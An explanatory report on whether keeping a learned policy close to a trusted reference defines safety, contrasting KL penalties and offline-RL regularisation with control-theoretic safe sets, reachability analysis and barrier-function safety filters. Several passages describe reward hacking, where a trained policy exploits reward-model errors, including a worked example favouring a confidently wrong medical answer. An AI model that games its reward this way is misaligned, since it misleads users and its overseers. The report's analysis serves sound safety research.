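# Is staying close to a reference policy a valid definition of safety?

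## What does it mean to define safety by closeness or by constraints?

A common way to define safety for robots, driving software and chatbots is by closeness to behaviour that people already trust, such as that of a careful human driver. The machine counts as safe as long as it behaves similarly. Another definition comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems. Under this definition, a machine is safe if it never violates set constraints, such as keeping an aircraft above its minimum altitude. The two definitions usually agree, because careful drivers rarely crash. The dispute is over whether closeness to trusted behaviour can define safety, or whether it only indicates safety when the trusted behaviour meets certain conditions.

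### Policies, references and hazards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a car, the situation is what the cameras and sensors record, and the actions are steering and braking. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the action is the text that comes next. Some policies always choose the same action in the same situation. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), for example, treats a policy as a function that maps an observation, such as one image from a front-facing camera, to a single action. The observation usually contains less information than the state, which is the full condition of the car and the road around it, including anything hidden behind a parked van.

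A training program produces a learned policy by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the policy's output matches recorded examples or earns a high score. Recorded examples of behaviour that people trust are called demonstrations, and the policy behind that behaviour is the trusted policy. The reference policy is the one that engineers compare the learned policy with or keep it close to. The two can be the same, but the reference is often a stand-in for the trusted policy. Consulting a human driver takes a lot of effort, so Zhang and Cho used a rule-based controller inside a racing simulator as their reference. They wrote that such a policy need not be optimal and "is assumed to be a good policy". Defining safety as closeness to the reference depends on that assumption.

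A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as ice on a bend, a pan of hot oil, or a request for help with making a poison. Hazards exist independently of demonstrations, which contain only the hazards that the demonstrator happened to meet.

### Two formulas

Write $\pi$ for the learned policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, $D$ for some measure of the distance between them and $\delta$ for a limit that somebody has chosen. The closeness definition then calls a policy safe if

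$$D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \delta .$$

The distance might be the difference between two steering angles. For language models, it is usually the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the reference's, averaged over actions drawn from the new policy.

For the constraint definition, write $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$ and $C$ for the constraint set, the set of states that do not themselves violate the safety requirement. A policy is safe if, under its control,

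$$x(t) \in C \quad \text{at all times } t \ge 0 .$$

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 introduced safety as the property of a program that bad things do not happen. In the paper's version, a system is safe with respect to a set if every path that starts inside the set stays inside it. People usually describe the set with a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside. For an altitude floor, $h$ is the aircraft's altitude minus the floor. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a system of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The constraints were an altitude floor and ceiling, limits on g-forces, and a geofence (a boundary on the map that the jet must not cross).

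Whether a system is safe under constraints depends on its future states as well as its present one. The 2022 paper *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fast car just behind an obstacle, which has not crashed yet but will crash whatever its policy does. Control engineers therefore work with a smaller safe set, made up of the states from which there is always an available action that keeps the system inside the constraint set.

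Many systems cannot satisfy a constraint at all times, and a weaker form of the constraint definition allows violations if they are rare enough. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a loss to each action and requires the expected loss to stay at or below a risk tolerance $\alpha$ that the user picks. For example, a protein design has a loss of one if no laboratory could produce it and zero otherwise. For chatbots, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures an unsafe rate, the fraction of responses to a set of harmful requests in which an automated judge finds real assistance. A ceiling on that rate would also be a constraint, though on outcomes rather than on a vehicle's position.

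### Closeness taken literally

Zhang and Cho's driving system very nearly defines safety as closeness to a reference policy. Under the formula for its ideal "safety policy", the driving policy's choice is safe exactly when its deviation from the reference driver does not exceed a threshold. The deviation was measured as the squared difference in steering angle and left out the brake. The paper states the actual aim, a car that never crashes or leaves the road, elsewhere.

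A second case comes from Siemens, where Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) trained controllers on recorded data in a simulator of industrial conditions. Their paper, *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, gives two definitions under the heading "Safety". The first takes the likelihood of an action under the policy that produced the data "as a measure of safety", and penalises actions that fall below a chosen likelihood. In the alternative, professionals set a permitted range for each sensor, and the policy can only choose actions that keep the readings in range. In one experiment the range was 30 to 70 for quantities that run from 0 to 100. They note that this second definition concerns the state rather than the earlier policy's behaviour.

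### Four claims about closeness

These cases are less common than looser statements, in which "we kept the policy close to the reference" and "we kept the policy safe" appear together without an explanation of how they are connected. Such wording can express at least four claims, which need very different evidence.

The boldest is that closeness is the definition of safety: to be safe is to be close, and there is nothing further to establish.

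A more careful claim treats closeness as a sufficient condition for safety. If the reference is safe and some further assumptions hold, then a policy close enough to it is also safe. Prinster and colleagues start with a reference already known to control the risk and use records of how often its actions violate the constraint to calculate how many times more likely the new policy may make any action than the reference does. They still define safety as an expected loss of at most $\alpha$, and they limit how far the new policy can move from the reference in order to meet that definition. They explain that without such a calculation, users who want to control risk at some level have to find the right setting by trial and error, because the available algorithms take a bound on divergence or a penalty weight instead of a risk level.

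Many methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) states that these constraints "do not imply safety", because the methods don't assume that the recordings are free of unsafe states. The paper's own method also keeps the policy close to a reference, but it connects closeness to safety by explicitly assuming that the reference never leaves the safe set.

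Closeness can also serve as a warning signal. On this view, a policy that drifts from its reference is more likely to be unsafe, although a policy can drift safely or become unsafe without drifting. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted robot policies by changing only the random noise from which a fixed model generates its movements. In simulation, the robots tolerated noise far from the original distribution. On real robots, such noise was associated with unsafe motions and emergency stops, and during one bead-placing experiment, in which some noise values climbed almost to their permitted maximum, the arm struck the table. This association comes from a small number of runs, and the paper does not present it as a safety guarantee. Its appendix "Why Behavior Anchoring Is Not a Safety Bound" explains that a guarantee about collisions or forces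 would need further assumptions about the model, the environment, the controller and the safe set.

Finally, closeness can be a way to make training work, which is what users of KL penalties usually claim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. The score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the textbook reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Training therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. He, Qu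 and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, name two purposes, to preserve the knowledge already in the reference policy and to reduce exploitation of the reward, known as reward hacking.

None of this defines safety, and some researchers consider the penalty weak even as protection. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

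He and colleagues also distinguish the penalty from a second kind of closeness, which keeps each update near the policy that immediately preceded it so that training does not collapse. The two are easy to confuse, but a calculation by Lu and colleagues shows that small updates can still take a policy far from the original. Suppose each update shifts the centre of a bell-shaped distribution by the same small amount in the same direction. The divergence from the original then grows with the square of the number of updates. If one update produces a divergence of 0.01 nats, a hundred produce a divergence of 100 nats.

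### A test for the definitions

A definition of safety is valid if it includes every safe policy and excludes every harmful one. It is usable if somebody can check whether a given policy meets it.

Testing a definition of safety requires a meaning of "safe" that does not come from that definition. This report uses the ordinary meaning, that a policy is safe if it does not cause the harm people want to avoid, or causes it no more often than they have agreed to tolerate. Someone could stipulate that "safe" means "close to the reference", and no evidence could refute that, but the people who build these systems want closeness for the sake of another goal, which for Zhang and Cho was a car that does not crash.

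Closeness is easier to check than constraints. Anyone who can run both policies can give them the same situations and compare the probabilities of their actions, without a list of hazards or a model of how the world will react. Prinster and colleagues build on this difference between the effects of an agent's actions, which are uncertain, and the probabilities each candidate policy assigns to those actions, which are known exactly. The constraint definition requires more information. The F-16 system, for example, needed a mathematical model of the aircraft, a function that encodes the safety requirement, and a backup manoeuvre that returns the jet to normal flight. Satisfying the constraints also doesn't guarantee safety. Singletary and colleagues call staying inside a set "a powerful proxy for safety", but a jet can stay above its altitude floor and still hit another aircraft if nobody wrote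 a constraint about other aircraft.

An example from cooking can illustrate "all" and "only". The reference is a family recipe for chicken in peanut sauce, which many guests have eaten without trouble.

| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the reference** | The cook follows the recipe for guests who have eaten the dish before. | *Unsafe imitation:* the cook follows the recipe to the letter for a guest with a peanut allergy. |
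| **Far from the reference** | *Safe novelty:* the cook leaves out the chicken and serves the sauce over potatoes to the same old guests. | The cook takes the chicken off the heat while it is still raw inside. |

If closeness were a valid definition of safety, the cells for unsafe imitation and safe novelty would be empty. No choice of the limit $\delta$ empties both. The cook with the allergic guest is at distance zero from the recipe, so even the strictest limit allows that dinner, as does any limit loose enough to allow the potatoes.

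The cases in the two cells affect the four claims differently. A single clear case in either cell refutes closeness as a definition of safety. Only unsafe imitation counts against closeness as a sufficient condition, and only where the condition's assumptions held. The potato example doesn't count against it, because a sufficient condition doesn't imply that distant policies are harmful. Distance from the reference can still serve as a warning signal despite cases of both kinds, provided that harm is more frequent far from the reference than near it. The value of closeness as a training device depends on the quality of the trained model, so the table has little bearing on it.

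### Swapping the labels

More generally, we should expect both cells to contain examples because the formula $D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ compares only two policies and has no term for harm.

A hypothetical pharmacy machine dispenses from one of two bottles. The reference policy chooses the left bottle 95 times in 100, and the new policy chooses it 99 times in 100, which puts the two policies about 0.025 nats apart by KL divergence. If the left bottle holds medicine and the right one holds poison, the new policy poisons one patient in 100, while the reference poisons five. If the contents are swapped, the new policy poisons 99 patients in 100, but the distance is still 0.025 nats because neither policy has changed. If the pharmacy tolerates two poisonings in 100, the new policy is safe before the swap and unsafe after it. The closeness rule gives the same verdict both times, whatever the limit,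 so one of its verdicts must be wrong. Under the constraint definition, the verdict changes because swapping the bottles changes which outcomes count as violations.

Nobody would choose a reference that poisons 95 patients in 100, but rejecting it requires a judgment about safety that closeness can't supply. The two pharmacies differ in how often their references do harm, and somebody had to find that out by looking at patients rather than distances. Starting points for language models are often far from harmless. Latif and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of harmful requests. An exact copy of that model would be at distance zero from it and would give unsafe answers at the same rate.

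*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier version only on benign requests, where the earlier behaviour was worth keeping. The method drops the penalty on harmful requests so that it doesn't restrict changes that make the model safer. The distance formula is the same for both kinds of request, and people who knew which requests were harmful decided where to apply it.

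Where closeness does support a conclusion about safety, the harm enters through a separate term. Prinster and colleagues describe the standard form of the argument, in which the risk of a new policy is at most the risk of the reference plus a penalty that grows with the distance:

$$\text{risk}(\pi) \;\le\; \text{risk}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + g\big(D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $g$ is an increasing function whose size depends, among other things, on how bad a single action can be. *SteinGate* (2026) uses a safety test of the same form, which adds the expected cost under a safe reference to a weighted measure of distance from that reference. Without the term for the reference's own risk, the inequality no longer limits the harm a policy can do. It could at most limit how much worse the policy is than the reference, so a policy close to a harmful reference could satisfy it and still be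 harmful.

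## How do training methods keep a policy close to a reference?

Most training methods that keep a policy close to a reference do so by changing the training score, usually by adding a KL penalty. The KL divergence and the policy that scores best under the penalty both have short formulas.

### KL divergence in numbers

For one situation with a list of possible actions $a$, the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is

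$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} .$$

The logarithm is the natural one, which makes the unit the nat. In the pharmacy example, the reference chose the left bottle 95 times in 100 and the new policy chose it 99 times in 100, so the sum has two terms:

$$0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.05} \approx 0.041 - 0.016 = 0.025 .$$

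The term for the right bottle is negative because the new policy chooses that bottle less often than the reference does. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if both policies give every action the same probability.

The order of the two policies matters because the formula averages over the new policy's actions. If it averaged over the reference's actions instead, the same two machines would be 0.041 nats apart. The two orders can differ far more when one policy takes an action that the other never takes. A new policy that gives up the right bottle and always chooses the left is only about 0.05 nats from the original reference. But if the reference always chooses left and the new policy chooses right once in 100 times, the fraction for the right bottle has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite, even if both bottles hold the correct medicine. With the order reversed,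 the divergence would be infinite when the new policy gives up an action, rather than when it takes up a new one.

Lu and colleagues point out that two policies that always give one exact output are also infinitely far apart if their outputs differ at all. Engineers can make the divergence finite by adding Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to both outputs. The divergence is then the squared difference between the outputs divided by $2\sigma^2$. Two steering angles one degree apart are 0.5 nats apart if $\sigma$ is one degree, and 50 nats apart if it is a tenth of a degree. The result therefore depends on the $\sigma$ that the engineers chose, and for a given $\sigma$ it is the same on an empty road as beside a cliff.

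### The penalised objective and its solution

Write $r(a)$ for the reward of an action and $\beta$ for the price per nat. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the new policy's actions. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta} .$$

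The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

Lu and colleagues give a short proof, which they describe as standard. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging it gives the reward as

$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z .$$

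Putting this into the objective makes the reference's probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) .$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy can score as high.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a medical question, and its reward model mistakenly gives the wrong answer the highest score.

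| Answer | Reward | Reference | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 1 | 70% | 41% | 0.04% |
| Thorough and correct | 2 | 29% | 47% | 1% |
| Confident and wrong | 4 | 1% | 12% | 99% |

At $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.70e^1 \approx 1.90$, $0.29e^2 \approx 2.14$ and $0.01e^4 \approx 0.55$. Their sum is 4.59, and dividing each product by it gives the percentages in the table. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exponents are 4, 8 and 16, and $e^{16}$, which is almost nine million, outweighs the reference's low probability for the wrong answer. The divergence from the reference is 0.30 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 4.5 nats at $\beta = 0.25$.

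*From Approximation to Emergence* describes how the best policy approaches the reference as $\beta$ grows, and concentrates on the highest-scoring answer that the reference can give as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Even the more cautious setting in the example makes the wrong answer twelve times as likely as before. The divergence stays small because it is an average over all three answers, whereas a likelihood-ratio cap would limit each answer separately.

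Rewards affect the best policy only through their differences. If the reward model lowered all three scores by 100, $Z$ would shrink to match and the best policy would stay the same. Reward models trained on comparisons have no meaningful zero, because a person who prefers one answer to another hasn't said whether either is acceptable. If every available answer is harmful, the best policy under the penalised objective is still a mixture of them.

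In principle, an answer that the reference never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its reward. But language models give every possible text some probability, though often a tiny one. If the reference would give an answer once in $10^{20}$ tries, a policy that always gives it is 46 nats from the reference. With a common penalty of 0.05 per nat, that policy loses 2.3 points of reward. If the reward model overrates the answer by more than that, training could still favor always giving it.

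### A price or a budget

Engineers can also set a KL budget and maximize reward within it, instead of penalizing each nat of divergence. In the chatbot example, a budget of 0.30 nats gives the same policy as a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$. Doubling every reward moves the policy under a fixed $\beta$ further from the reference, just as halving $\beta$ would, but doesn't change the policy under a fixed budget.

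In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty weight but different random starting points sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and had a controller adjust the weight by at most 2% at each step, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too near. The target was 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text. These limits are loose for passages of about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), since a policy at 10 nats could always write a passage that the reference would write once in 22,000 tries.

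According to lecture slides by Lambert, who wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, practitioners have since returned to a KL penalty with a small fixed coefficient, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term.

### What the penalty was for

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that write melodies and design molecules. The team first trained a network to predict the next note in existing melodies and kept a fixed copy of it. They then trained a second network to follow rules of music theory, penalizing it for diverging from the copy. They had no complete formula for a good melody, and wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Training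 on the data alone wasn't enough either, because the first network's melodies tended to wander. The penalty let the team use the rules to correct the melodies without losing what the network had learned from real music, and it also kept the output varied.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a large language model, GPT-2, with a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations of a text. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid. In the style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, since people judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained to sound positive produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

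Staying near the reference can keep a model's text fluent while the reward still determines what the text is about. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports an accident in which a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed near natural language while being optimized for the lowest ratings. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team discovered the problem only after training had finished.

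*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalty to train models that summarise Reddit posts. The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and to keep it similar to what the reward model had seen in training. People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. This method became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

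*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model. The reward model is trained on labelled pairs of the starting model's answers, and the policy's answers resemble those less as training continues. The reward model's scores keep rising while quality as judged by people stagnates or falls. More labels on the starting model's answers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a reward model that can't match human judgment everywhere will fit it best where the labels are. In a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the data.

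They call this protection the penalty's main purpose. But a reward model is accurate if it agrees with the people who compared the answers, so the penalty protects against harm only if those people recognised the harm and marked it down.

### Behaviour regularisation in offline reinforcement learning

Robots and industrial controllers often have to learn from a fixed set of recordings, because trial and error on the real machine is slow or dangerous. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the argument for staying close to the reference policy is based on how the methods estimate value.

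The value of an action is the total reward a policy is expected to get after taking it. A training program can't play out every possible future, so a common method estimates the value as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. Some of those next actions may be missing from the recordings, and the values the network outputs for them are guesses.

Suppose three actions are available, each with a true value of 1, and the recordings cover only two of them. If the network guesses 5 for the third, the program treats it as the best action and uses the 5 to estimate the value of the preceding situation. The error then spreads to earlier situations. Guesses that are too low do much less damage, because the program uses the highest value. If the policy could act in the world, it would try the third action, receive 1 and correct the estimate, but it can't do this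 when it learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

Lu and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this error in simulated robots, even though their training kept collecting new attempts. One of their methods moves the policy towards the noise with the highest estimated value, normally within a limit on the noise's size. When they removed the limit, the noise drifted further from its starting point, and the largest value targets stayed above 1, the highest total reward possible. The best success rate fell from 93.4% to 32.0%. Another method, which imitates the noise from successful attempts and gives more weight to the better ones, reached 87.2% without a limit. Its weights have the same kind of exponential factor as the formula for $\pi^*$.

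The remedy is to hold the policy near the recorded behaviour, where the value estimates have data behind them. Lim and colleagues review several ways to do this:

- A cloning term gives the policy extra credit for assigning high probability to the recorded actions. The method TD3+BC adds a term of this kind to its policy updates.
- A divergence penalty or limit keeps the policy's action probabilities near those of the policy that made the recordings. BEAR is an example.
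- A support constraint only allows actions that the recorded policy might plausibly have taken. BCQ learns a model of the recorded behaviour and chooses among the actions that this model generates, so a rare action is acceptable but one outside the recorded behaviour isn't.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, so that the policy is less likely to choose them.

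Lim and colleagues write that these methods are mainly meant to provide statistical reliability when data are limited. For that purpose, recordings of dangerous driving would work as well as recordings of careful driving if they covered the actions the policy might take. Value estimates would be accurate near the data in both cases, and whether the car avoided a crash would depend on how much the reward function penalised crashing.

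Keeping a policy near a reference for offline learning is easy to confuse with doing so for safety. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, mentions in a single sentence that researchers keep policies near a reference in offline learning "or to enforce safety". Both aims use the same formula, which reduces the reward at each step by a coefficient times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference. It then sums the results over the states the new policy visits.

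*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the penalty provides "limited safety guarantees" when training physical robots. The penalty changes which behaviour training favours on average, but it doesn't block any single action, so a robot can still make a dangerous movement. The paper's method instead combines the learned policy with a hand-written controller each time the robot acts, and gives the controller more influence where the learned policy is uncertain. This is closer to what a robot's owner would want, although it assumes the hand-written controller is cautious.

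### Fixed and moving references

The reference can stay fixed or change during training. Jaques et al., Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. each used a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the reference is most often the model after instruction tuning, but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. The widely used algorithms PPO and TRPO limit how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it, so their reference changes with each update.

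In the bell-curve calculation by Lu and colleagues, a penalty measured from a moving reference misses most of the drift. With a standard deviation of one, a step of 0.1 moves the policy $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats, and 100 steps in the same direction move it $10^2/2 = 50$ nats from the start. If training penalizes each step relative to the one before, the penalties add up to only 0.5 nats. A reward that favours a direction at one step will often favour it at the next, so training doesn't choose directions at random. If it did, the policy would end about 0.5 nats from the start on average.

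Moving the reference can still be sensible. Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model after every 100,000 training samples, reweighting the old labels to make it more accurate for the current policy's answers. Because this changed where the reward model was reliable, they also moved the reference to the current policy. In a summarisation test judged by a larger reward model instead of people, the trained model beat human-written summaries 59.6% of the time with the original reference, 67.5% when only the reference moved, and 71.7% with the full method. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the fixed reference had kept the model from writing better summaries.

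The team acknowledges that moving the reference weakens the constraint. This does little harm when the constraint is meant to keep the reward model accurate, because the reference can move with the region where the reward model works. But if people trust the original reference for its safety record, they can't use that record as evidence that a policy 50 nats away is safe, however small each step was.

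A fixed reference prevents this kind of drift, but it would not guarantee that the robots in Lu and colleagues' experiments avoid collisions. The divergence between the movements can't be larger than the divergence between the noise distributions behind them, so if the noise stays close to its original distribution, the movements do too. But the formula for the noise divergence includes only the centre and spread of the noise, not the position of the table, the force of the gripper or the limits of the joints. The same shift in the noise could move the arm slightly or drive it into the table, depending on the model and the surroundings. Lu and colleagues write that physical safety "remains an experimental and engineering requirement".

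## How does control theory define safety as a set of states?

Control theory starts with facts that the KL formula leaves out, such as where the obstacle is, how fast the machine is moving and how hard it can brake. A car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road illustrates the method. The car's state is its distance $d$ to the obstacle and its speed $v$. Its only action is braking, which can reduce its speed by at most 8 m/s each second ($a = 8$ m/s²).

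### The constraint set and the safe set

The car must not hit the obstacle, so the constraint set contains every state with $d \ge 0$. That includes a car 10 m away and travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), although this car is certain to crash. Even with full braking, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time, which are those where

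$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0 .$$

The value of $h$ is the distance that would be left in front of the car if it braked fully to a stop now. It is 20 m at a distance of 45 m and a speed of 20 m/s, and −15 m for the car only 10 m away.

Because of this gap between the two sets, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines safety through invariance. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every path that starts in the set stays in it. A set is control invariant if every state in it has an available action that keeps the system in the set, which means that some policy would make the set forward invariant.

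The car's constraint set isn't control invariant, because at 10 m the car can't stop in time even with full braking, but the safe set is, because full braking keeps $h$ constant until the car stops. Whether the safe set is also forward invariant depends on the driving policy. If the policy always starts braking 26 m from the obstacle, the car stays in the set at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the car needs 56 m to stop, so it leaves the set long before it starts braking.

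The safe set contains smaller control-invariant sets. The states in which the car is parked form one, since a parked car can stay parked. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, note that a robot confined to such a set never collides but also does nothing useful. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. Keeping the machine within any control-invariant set inside the constraint set prevents the specified harm, but engineers look for the largest such set because it restricts the machine least.

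### A large deviation and a small one

Suppose a human demonstrator approaches at 20 m/s, brakes fully from 26 m and stops 1 m short of the obstacle. Two learned policies approach at the same speed and also brake fully, but at different moments. The early policy starts at 60 m, which is 1.7 seconds before the demonstrator would, and stops with 35 m to spare. The late policy starts 0.1 seconds after the demonstrator, when the car is 24 m away, and hits the obstacle at

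$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24} = 4 \text{ m/s} .$$

A limit on the timing difference that allows the early policy also allows the late one, which crashes. A limit of 0.05 seconds would exclude both, but choosing that number requires knowing that the demonstrator had 1 m to spare at 20 m/s, which is information about the safe set.

When the two policies start braking, $h$ is 35 m for the early one and −1 m for the late one, so its sign separates them correctly. The late car left the safe set as it passed the 25 m mark, about two seconds before the collision, while it was still well inside the constraint set.

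### Computing the largest safe set

For one car and one obstacle, a formula taught in school gives the safe set. For most machines, engineers have to compute it. Reachability analysis does this by working backwards from the set of states that violate the constraint. It adds every state from which all available actions lead into this set within one short time step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The states outside this set form the largest safe set.

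With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first round adds the states at 20 m/s that are less than 1.96 m from the obstacle, because the car travels that far in 0.1 seconds even under full braking. The boundary at 20 m/s reaches 16 m after ten rounds and 25 m after 25 rounds. Further rounds add nothing at this speed, because the car would already have stopped.

The usual version, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, stores a number for each state rather than a yes or no. For the car, this could be the closest it will come to the obstacle if it brakes as well as possible. The car is closest once it has stopped, so this number is $h$. If wind or other road users can interfere, the number is calculated for the worst they could do. Hsu and colleagues trace this to Rufus Isaacs's study of pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. The controller is the evader, and the disturbance, here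 the wind or other road users, is the pursuer.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid for the car's two variables has 10,000 points, while a grid for a machine with ten variables would have $10^{20}$. Hsu and colleagues say the calculation is practical for general systems only up to about six continuous variables.

### Control barrier functions

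A control barrier function replaces the search through all possible futures with a limit on how fast $h$ may fall at the current moment. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) starts from Nagumo's theorem. For a system without control inputs, a set described by a smooth function $h$ is forward invariant if and only if $h$ is not falling at the boundary, where $h = 0$.

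Some earlier methods required that $h$ never fall anywhere, which is far too strict. If $u$ is the braking, the distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $-u$, so

$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v u}{a} = -v\left(1 - \frac{u}{a}\right),$$

where the dot means the rate of change. This is negative whenever the car is moving and not braking fully. A rule that $h$ must never fall would therefore require full braking even with a kilometre of clear road ahead.

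The barrier condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h .$$

The decay rate $\gamma$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. If the condition always holds, $h$ can't fall faster than an exponential curve, so $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. For $h$ to count as a control barrier function, every state in the set must have an available action that satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always satisfies it because it makes $\dot h$ zero.

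Distance alone would not work as $h$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which contains no $u$, so the condition would place no limit on the braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the general requirement that the action has to appear in the first derivative of $h$. Subtracting the stopping distance makes $u$ appear in that derivative.

At 45 m and 20 m/s, $h$ is 20 m. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the condition becomes

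$$-20\left(1 - \frac{u}{8}\right) \ge -0.5 \times 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \ge 4 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

The car must brake at half strength or harder, although it could still wait another second before braking fully. The value of $\gamma$ determines how early braking begins.

| Distance at 20 m/s | $h$ | Least braking, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Least braking, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
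| 60 m | 35 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 45 m | 20 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | 6.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 26 m | 1 m | 7.8 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

Both settings keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but with the higher one the filter intervenes later and brakes abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch, 2025) recommends early, gentle intervention for machines with slow actuators or noisy measurements.

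### From the condition to a filter

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. The controller, which engineers call the nominal controller, proposes an action $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter applies the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \dot h \ge -\gamma h .$$

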